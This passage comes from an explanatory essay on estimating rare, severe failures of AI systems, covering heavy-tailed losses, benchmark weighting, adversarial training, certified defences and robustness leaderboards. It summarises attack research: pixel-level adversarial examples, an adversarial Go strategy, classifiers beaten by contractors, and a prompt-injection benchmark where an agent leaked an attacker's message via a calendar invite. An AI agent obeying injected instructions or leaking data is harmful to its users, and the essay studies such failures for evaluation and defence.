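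These are the company's own figures, although it publishes the list of crashes behind them. An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Results for individual cities need more caution. Waymo estimated that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Its cars had none, a reduction of 100%, but typical drivers would also have had none over that distance about 30% of the time.

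### What every such bound assumes

The rule of three applies only when tests are independent. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the rewordings of a question always pass or fail together, they count as only 100 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%.

A single bound can also hide large differences between situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that one overall failure probability rarely suits a machine learning component, because its performance depends so much on context. Suppose a camera system passes 10,000 tests, of which only 100 took place in heavy rain. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03% overall but 3% in heavy rain. Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and weight it by how often those conditions occur. This shows engineers where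 evidence is scarce, though they still have to collect more.

The mix of test inputs must also match the mix in use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers models that stop learning after training and always give the same response to the same input. Such a model gets a fixed set of inputs wrong, so its probability of failure is the probability that an input belongs to that set. As with model B, that probability depends on who sends the inputs.

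Finally, the system must stay the same during testing. A strict tester would restart the count after every update because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Waymo instead pools the mileage of successive software versions, arguing that this is normal practice in car safety research and that dividing the data would weaken the statistics. The pooled record is good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about the latest version. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It later checks that judgment against the crash record.

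### Design, redundancy and staged release

Engineers can object that the rule of three ignores most of their reasons for trusting a system. Airliners depend on software that nobody tested for the 340,000 years the rule would require. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

One reason is careful design. According to Pai, aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require a more rigorous development process where failures would be more serious. Reviewers can check conventional code against written requirements. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, and reviewers often can't explain why an input leads to a particular output. Pai expects aviation regulators to require numerical targets for machine learning components as well as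 a rigorous process. Testing would then have to supply more of the evidence for these components, whose design supplies less of it than conventional code's does.

Redundancy helps more when the backup is much simpler than the main system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how this kind of design reduces the evidence needed for high confidence. In the basic case, engineers test the complex main system to estimate how often it fails and examine the simple backup to judge whether it contains any faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 uses and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a given use is at most one in a million. The assessor can reach this figure without observing a million uses, but must justify multiplying the two probabilities.

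A poorly understood model can serve as the complex channel if engineers can build a simple check on the harm they fear. A short program can block every command that deletes a database but can't recognise all harmful medical advice. If the check is a second neural network, both may fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found with independently written programs, and models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

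Engineers can also require less reliability from the model. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a prohibited area. The pilots are already watching for the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, and the machine learning component may fail on two flights in 10,000. By the rule of three, about 15,000 failure-free flights would demonstrate that it meets this limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar policy in the British nuclear industry, where designers following the guidelines could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the protection had to come from separate safety systems.

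Staged release provides evidence from real use, with more realistic inputs than a laboratory offers. A developer can begin in what Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, where a component processes real inputs but has no influence on safety, and then release it to gradually larger groups. Each stage without a failure supports only a limited expansion. After n uses without a failure, the 95% bound still allows up to 30 failures in the next 10n uses. For an assessor who began with no opinion, the chance of completing that next stage without a failure is only one in eleven. A developer can accept those odds when failures are small enough to repair and learn from, but staged release gives no chance to do so if the first failure is the catastrophe.

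## The ludic fallacy and losses dominated by rare events

The rule of three assumes that the tester knows what counts as a failure and draws from a fixed set of inputs, as in a game of chance. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, uses the term ludic fallacy (from the Latin for "game") for treating real uncertainty as if it had the known odds of a game. He explains the term in *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, a draft chapter of his 2007 book *The Black Swan*.

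In one example, Taleb asks two people to assume that a coin is fair, then says he has tossed it 99 times and got heads every time. Dr John, an engineer who works as an actuary, puts the chance of tails on the next toss at one half. Fat Tony, a streetwise businessman, says it is no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded. Dr John is right within the stated rules, but a fair coin would produce 99 heads in a row only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Someone who initially put the chance that the coin always lands heads at one in a million should now be almost certain that it does. Ordinary probability theory therefore supports Tony's answer for anyone who thought a loaded coin possible in the first place.

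Taleb's other example is a Las Vegas casino that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance. The largest losses it suffered or narrowly avoided had nothing to do with gambling. The casino lost about $100 million when a tiger maimed the star of its main show. An injured contractor tried to dynamite the building. An employee hid tax forms for years, which put the casino's licence at risk. The owner broke gambling law by using casino money to ransom his kidnapped daughter. Taleb estimates that these actual and potential losses were nearly 1,000 times larger than those in the casino's models. He doesn't show the calculation, and gambling losses may have been small partly because the surveillance worked.

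The chapter comes closest to the habituation claim in a footnote. There, Taleb repeats a colleague's suggestion that competitive fighting trains athletes to ignore anything the rules forbid, such as a hidden knife, so champions might be the most vulnerable people in a real fight. He offers no evidence for this.

### Unknown odds and heavy tails

The casino story combines two problems that people often treat as one. The managers had not modelled the tiger attack, and it cost far more than a lucky gambler could win. Either problem can occur without the other. Someone who bets $1 a toss on a coin of unknown bias doesn't know the odds but can never lose more than $1 at a time.

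*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses the St Petersburg game, in which the odds are fully known, as an illustration. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected payoff, making it infinite. Model B from the opening example also has known odds, yet one input in 10,000 produces nearly all of its expected loss.

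Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law. In the simplest version, the Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. The mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The share of the expected loss that comes from losses above x is x^(−(α − 1)). For α = 1.1, the mean is 11, and the formulas give these results:

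| Losses above | Frequency | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 14 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 million | 25% |

A sample of 1,000 losses has about a 60% chance of containing none above 1,000. Such samples average about 5.5, half the true mean, and the error cannot be detected from the data in them. With an exponent of 3, losses above 1,000 would account for only a millionth of the expected loss, and the sample average would be a good estimate of the true mean.

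The exponent is hard to estimate from data. Chen and Wang describe the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest observations, roughly the top 1% to 5%. If an analyst has 1,000 losses and estimates an exponent of 1.1 from the top 50, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3. That range includes both 1.4, which would mean an average loss of 3.5, and values of 1 or less, which would make the average infinite.

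Losses are limited in practice, since nobody can lose more money than exists. When a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the actual average therefore depends on the largest possible loss. If the exponent is 0.7 and no loss can exceed a million, the mean is about 208. Raising the limit to a billion raises the mean to about 1,670.

### How benchmarks weight errors

A model's expected loss in use is

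L = Σ p(x) × c(x) × ℓ(x)

where p(x) is how often input x occurs, c(x) is the cost of getting it wrong, and ℓ(x) is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it doesn't. A standard benchmark replaces p(x) × c(x) with the same weight, 1/n, for each of the n tasks on a fixed list. This is convenient because nobody has to agree on frequencies or costs, and it does little harm when errors matter about equally. In wind-power forecasting they don't. An error of one metre per second can decide whether a turbine produces any power when the wind is light, but may make almost no difference in a strong wind. An average over all forecasts treats the two errors alike.

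In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that someone can be right about most yes-or-no questions and still lose heavily, and that heavy tails widen this gap between accuracy and payoff. But he points out that machine learning can capture complicated payoffs well, because developers can choose the loss function. Equal weighting is therefore a convention that benchmark designers could change.

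The closed set of outcomes is harder to correct. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested agents that handled email, calendars and files while an attacker hid instructions in the material they read. One defence removed the email tool and appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 40% to zero. But in one run, the agent sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it counted this run as a successful defence. Heavier weights for serious errors would not have helped, because the benchmark recorded no error. Owiredu-Ashley found the leak by using a seven-level scale to grade the severity of each of the agent's actions.

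### Evidence from AI and comparable harms

The results for models A and B and for the Pareto distribution follow from arithmetic alone. Whether losses from AI have a heavy tail is an empirical question, and we cannot settle it with the available records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from an MIT tracker. The tracker rates severity on an ordinal scale, which shows that one incident was worse than another but not by how much, so nobody can estimate a tail exponent from its ratings.

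In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because each year their index of incidents roughly doubled while usage grew about 4.5-fold. Over a similar period, the most serious cases grew worse, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers with a commercial interest in the subject, conclude only that losses "could become heavy-tailed". They also caution that the index data are noisy and cover a short period.

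A larger maximum is weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier, because the maximum tends to grow with the number of incidents even when the distribution stays the same. With a tail exponent of 1.1, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest about 3.5 times as big.

Pandemics have a much longer record. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Three of the epidemics (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu) account for nearly three-quarters of the deaths. The analysis implies an exponent of about 0.6 and so an apparently infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb then limited the possible death toll to the number of people alive, which gave a mean of 7 million.

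Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that the evidence for a power law was inconclusive because a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, could explain the data equally well. Simulated log-normal data also produced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. This disagreement has limited bearing on the argument about benchmarks. Under Corral's fitted log-normal, the largest 1% of epidemics would still cause about three-quarters of expected deaths, even excluding any epidemic with more deaths than the world has people.

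Cyber losses are a closer comparison, because AI agents act through the same computer systems. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost in a breach. Later studies cited by Chen and Wang put the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. But other studies, reviewed in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), fitted breach sizes with a log-normal distribution or a power law with an upper limit. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that the mean loss exceeded the median in every category of incident, though estimates of the tail varied widely for at least one category.

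These comparisons apply best to AI failures that spread. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows that when a harm grows exponentially, ordinary variation in the growth rate can produce a power law in the final damage. Harm from a program that copies itself could grow this way, unlike harm from a wrong answer in a single conversation. Trout and colleagues argue that very large losses could also come from one defect affecting many customers at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

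### Severity weights and extreme value theory

Every model leaves things out, including the Pareto distribution, so an omission from a benchmark matters only if accounting for it would change the decision. In medicine, the harm from errors can easily change the decision.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a medical benchmark that accounts for the severity of harm. For it, 29 physicians made 12,747 judgments about the benefit or harm of possible actions in 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical tools. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. OpenAI also graded unsafe answers on a four-level scale of harm in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), and reported that a new training method made failures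 less frequent and the remaining ones less severe.

Weights cannot correct for failures that never occur in a test. If model B wipes no records in a 1,000-item test, its cost-weighted score will be about 0.005 per input. If it wipes one customer's records, the score will be about 10. Both are far from the true figure of 1.005. Testers can get a better estimate by including many more high-stakes cases than occur in ordinary use and then correcting for how common those cases are, but they must know in advance which cases are dangerous.

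Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the chance of losses larger than any on record. For a large class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, so analysts can fit a curve to the largest recorded losses and extrapolate. Dutch engineers used the theory to decide how high to build dykes, and Cirillo and Taleb recommend it for pandemics, so Taleb is not opposed to mathematical models of rare events. Researchers have also begun to apply extreme value methods to language models. The method requires losses measured in numbers and a process that stays reasonably stable. Analysts can't use it to predict a different kind of event, such as the casino's loss from the tiger, which could not have been predicted from records of gambling losses.

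### Proposals for probabilistic safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks have many of the same limitations. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had already defined, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues propose that designers estimate risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, a method borrowed from engineering.

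Their first step is to adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

One model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a dataset of real queries, self-harm made up 0.05% and hate or toxicity made up 0.14%. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its frequency gives about one unsafe answer in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. The second rate is about six times the first, although the failure rates differ only by a factor of about two. This calculation accounts for frequency but still treats the two harms as equally serious.

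To account for severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized service in a year. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that try to trick the model (1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and damages of $31,591 per case. The result is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000 and describe as illustrative.

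Rare, very large awards matter even in this small example. Yu and colleagues label the $31,591 a mean on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of those awards. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, the spread in the paper implies an ordinary mean about 13 times higher and an expected annual cost of about $175,000.

Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model, largely because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Pass rates alone would not show this difference. However, the severity scale runs from 0 to 1, and its highest level counts only ten times as much as its lowest nonzero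 level, which is too narrow a range for a heavy-tailed harm.

Even with good data, a risk estimate depends on how the assessor defines the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can look improbable in a single interaction but probable across a whole population. If a harm occurs once in a million queries, a service that handles 3.6 million queries a year has about a 97% chance of causing it at least once in that year. The assessor must also decide whether to use the upper or lower end of an uncertain estimate, which depends partly on whether missed harms or unnecessary regulation seem worse. Yu and colleagues favour caution, and suggest adding safety margins and treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use. But the lower bound can be wrong if the benchmark consists of unusually difficult attacks, since ordinary users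 may cause far fewer failures.

None of these methods turns a warning about unknown odds into a probability. Someone who hears that a model might fail in a way nobody has listed learns nothing about how often it will. When the tail is known to follow a power law, uncertainty about the exponent tends to raise the expected loss. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.5, the corresponding means are 21 and 3, which average 12, whereas using the midpoint, 1.275, gives 4.6. But the analyst has to know which exponents are possible and how likely each one is. Without that knowledge, the choice depends on a decision rule such as precaution.

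## Experiments on worst-case performance within machine learning

One rule for worst-case safety is to prepare for the most damaging input within a stated set, however unlikely that input is. Machine learning researchers have applied this rule to image classifiers for more than a decade. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network mislabel pictures it had classified correctly. They found such changes for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The changes were barely visible to people but caused a leading photograph classifier to label multiple pictures as an ostrich. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

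Random noise did far less damage than deliberately chosen changes. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. One small network made no mistakes on its training images under random noise of size 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), but chosen changes averaging 0.058 fooled it on all of them. A tester who sampled random variations of these digits would have seen no failures and, by the rule of three, could have reported a very low failure rate. That rate would have been correct for random noise, but it would have been no use against an attacker because the rare failures lay close to every image.

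Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described these changes as "intentionally worst-case perturbations" and trained a network on them, which also reduced its errors on ordinary digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the general method, adversarial training, as an optimisation problem. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the expected loss E[L(f_θ(x), y)], where x is an image and y its correct label. Adversarial training looks for parameters that minimise

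E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over all changes δ of size at most ε

The paper traces problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1940s. In the most studied version, on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, ε allows each colour value to move by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change to each picture in a batch.
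2. Calculate which way to move each colour value to raise the loss, move it slightly in that direction, and cut back any change larger than ε.
3. Repeat the second step, typically ten times in all.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with the extra work, each round of training takes about nine times as much compute.

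Adversarial training takes the worst case over small changes to each picture, but still averages over pictures. The usual score, robust accuracy, does the same, since it is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Like ordinary accuracy, it doesn't measure how much damage each mistake does.

Researchers cannot try every allowed change to a picture, so they run several strong attacks and count the picture as safe if all of them fail. An untried attack might still succeed, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

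### Certified defences

Some researchers have looked for provable defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label.

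Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same under any change to the picture of size less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

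Suppose σ is 0.5 and a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" assigns "cat" to 90% of the noisy copies. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change a single colour value by 163 out of 255, or a thousand of them by 5 each, and the answer would still be "cat".

The proof works because moving the picture by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share labelled "cat" can only fall gradually. For the most fragile classifier consistent with the 90% figure, that share falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This gives 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64.

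For a neural network, the tester has to estimate p_A from samples. The rule of three works unusually well here because the tester generates the noise and so knows its distribution. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is 1.37. Using ten times as many copies raises R only to 1.72.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. The proof also covers only small changes to a given picture, and a photograph of the same object from another angle differs in far too many pixels to fall within the radius.

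### Worst groups and worst fractions

A model can also fail badly on one kind of input when no one is attacking it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, so a network could do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

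Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimise over θ the largest, over groups g, of E[L(f_θ(x), y) | group g]

The Waterbirds dataset has four groups of pictures, one for each combination of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. They tested both methods with and without a strong penalty that stops the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly.

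| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

Group DRO with the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost 25 percentage points and reduced average accuracy by 0.7 points. The penalty matters because a large network can memorise its training set. Training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the method has no worst group to improve. On a dataset of faces, adding the penalty to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1%, which was no better than ordinary training, to 86.7%.

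But someone has to define the groups beforehand and label the training data with them. A model can also remain sensitive to changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when the make-up of the smallest group changes, such as its mix of bird species. The worst-group accuracy of one of the best existing methods fell by about 34.7%.

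Conditional value at risk, the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, needs no group labels. One way to calculate it is

CVaR_α = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

The best t is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. The second term adds the average excess over t within that fraction. Training a model to minimise this quantity focuses on the examples the model currently handles worst.

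The choice of α determines how close the measure is to an average or to a worst case. For the record-wiping model B, the measure rises from the expected loss of 1.005 at α = 100% to 10,000, the loss from one wiped record, at α = 0.01%. But a smaller α requires more test data, because fewer items fall within the worst fraction. Mislabelled examples are also a problem. They tend to collect in the worst fraction because a model that gets them right appears to have a high loss.

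### A decade of broken defences

These methods show that researchers could define worst-case performance precisely and sometimes improve it, but many who claimed an improvement were wrong. Carlini, who has spent much of his career testing such claims, described their track record in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers in Vienna in July 2024.

During the talk, he played a recording of himself breaking a defence published that year at a leading computer security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right. When he ran the paper's own attack, accuracy on the sample rose to 100%, which should have been a warning, since an attack is supposed to cause mistakes. He then changed one character in the test, and accuracy fell to 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among the ten classes.

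The details match SABRE, the subject of Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). Its developers had reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change pixels enough to turn any picture solid grey. That accuracy is impossible, because a solid grey picture contains no information about the original. After Carlini broke the first version, they revised the code three times, and each time a tiny correction to the test defeated the new version. They had also compared SABRE with an earlier defence that they knew other researchers had broken, but they didn't mention this or try a similar attack on SABRE.

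Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples written over ten years and judged that the field had made very limited progress. Accuracy under attack had seemed to improve steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. This happened even though image classifiers are unusually easy to check. The same calculus that trains a network can be used to search for its mistakes, and Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence worked. He knew of nobody who could do that for a language model, where researchers struggle even to define failure mathematically.

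He also argued for studying attackers even when the worry is about accidents, because if someone deliberately trying to cause a failure cannot do so, chance will not cause it either. This assumes an attacker who would find any failure that exists, but real attackers overlook things, as the designers of these defences did when they tested their own work. A successful attack also does not show that an accident is likely, since random noise almost never produced the changes chosen in the digit experiments.

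The organisers' summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), records his advice to choose problems carefully and develop good evaluation methods before spending years on solutions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and algorithms can still consistently get round developers' safeguards on language models, although this now takes much more effort.

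### The robustness leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the benchmark *RobustBench* because robustness tests were prone to errors that made defences look better than they were. They ran every submitted model through AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and published the results. In an earlier large re-evaluation, almost every defence had proved less robust under AutoAttack than originally reported.

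The table lists several CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench as of April 2026. The last column accounts for any stronger attack on the same model.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Best model of October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
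| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The best figure rose by about 22 percentage points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 8 between 2020 and 2024. Carlini was right that progress had slowed, though the later work still removed nearly a quarter of the remaining errors. No entry was newer than 2024, which could mean that nobody had done better or that researchers had moved on to other problems and stopped submitting.

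Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 rank near the bottom of the list. They classified between 89% and 94% of ordinary pictures correctly but no more than 1.35% under attack, and one scored 0%. They were therefore hardly better protected than a network with no defence.

The leaderboard exposed those errors, but it also gave researchers a new number to raise. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a component to the model by Bartoldson and colleagues and reported a record accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, up from 73.71%. A stronger attack reduced the figure to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the original model's score, so the new component may have done nothing except make AutoAttack less effective. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still gave 75.28% for this model and called it the most robust. RobustBench prints the corrected figure beside the AutoAttack one, but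 anyone who reads only the AutoAttack column would make the same mistake.

Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will close the remaining gap. They trained their best model on 300 million synthetic pictures and estimated how accuracy grows with computing power. Their curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They then showed pictures altered by attacks to a small number of people, who also got only about 90% right, because the rest no longer looked like their labels. Part of the apparent failure therefore comes from the test, since a perfect score would require a network to give labels that people would consider wrong.

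That still leaves a gap of about 16 points between the best network and people. Salvatore and colleagues suggest a geometrical explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The natural pictures in one class vary along only about 20 dimensions, but the pictures that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary along about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to people. The pictures that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore fill so much of the space that almost every picture lies close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were harder to fool. This correlation does not prove that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

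Making models robust to attack also lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on pixel changes, adversarial training reduced this accuracy by an average of 7.9 points where models of the same architecture could be compared directly. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, while the leading robust model gets 93.68% right and so makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes.

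Whether the robust model's lower accuracy on ordinary pictures is acceptable depends on how many pictures come from attackers and how harmful the mistakes are. If all mistakes are equally harmful and attacks always succeed against the ordinary classifier, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers send more than about 7% of the pictures. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one picture in 1,300. Developers who always choose the model with the higher robust accuracy, or always the one with the higher average accuracy, are therefore making an assumption about how common attacks are and how much harm they do.

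### Superhuman Go programs

Even systems that outperform humans can have poor worst-case performance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversarial program beat KataGo without playing Go well. Its moves looked weak, but they drew KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and such positions seldom arose in those games. People could use the same strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo this way.

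In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three possible fixes: a version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the trap, a version trained against a succession of new attackers, and a program with a different network design. Some withstood the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning between 78% and 91% of games, mostly with new variations on the ring.

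Go ought to be a favourable case for defenders because the rules are fixed, each game has a clear winner, and programs train against an opponent from the start. The results are strong evidence that a system with superhuman average performance can still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes the broader claim that all contemporary machine learning systems have such weaknesses, which experiments on Go and images alone could not establish.

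### Redwood's attempt at high reliability

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to ensure that a language model continuing short stories never produced a passage in which someone got hurt. A second model, a classifier, was supposed to block any such passage. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that a developer could not allow even once. Contractors searched for injurious passages that the classifier would let through, and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found.

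The training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find another failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool that suggested changes, and from 20 to 44 without it. The classifier remained as good as before on ordinary text. This was an improvement, but the classifier was still far from unbeatable, since a contractor could defeat it in under an hour.

Later that year, Redwood published a more critical assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had hoped to build a system with no failures that anyone could find, but reported that it had fallen well short. The researchers still found failures when they sampled prompts and continuations at random, and adversarial training had not made these less frequent. They also acknowledged that their first announcement had been too positive. They thought better training choices might have changed the result,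 so they did not conclude that the goal was impossible. Measurement was part of the difficulty, and later researchers have looked for faster ways to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs.

### Two readings of the record

This work refutes the strongest version of the habituation claim. Machine learning researchers defined the worst case mathematically, built training methods around it and proved guarantees, and they published much of this at conferences that also reward benchmark results. But these researchers could still be a specialised minority, even with thousands of papers on robustness.

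The way the defences failed gives some support to a more modest version of the claim. Their designers often ran attacks that the defence happened to block and treated a high score as proof of safety. Researchers could plausibly pick up this habit from test sets, which stay the same whatever a researcher does, whereas an attacker studies the defence and changes tactics. It may also matter that Carlini, who exposed many of the errors, calls himself a computer security person.

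But the background of the people involved does not fully fit this explanation. Reviewers at a security conference accepted SABRE, though they should have been the least likely to accept a paper in which an attack made the system more accurate. Redwood's researchers had organised their project around catastrophic failure and still overstated their first results. Wanting one's own idea to work and needing to publish something positive would produce the same errors even without benchmarks. Separating these causes would require comparing the errors of defence designers trained in machine learning with those of designers trained in security, and nobody has done this for the cases described here.

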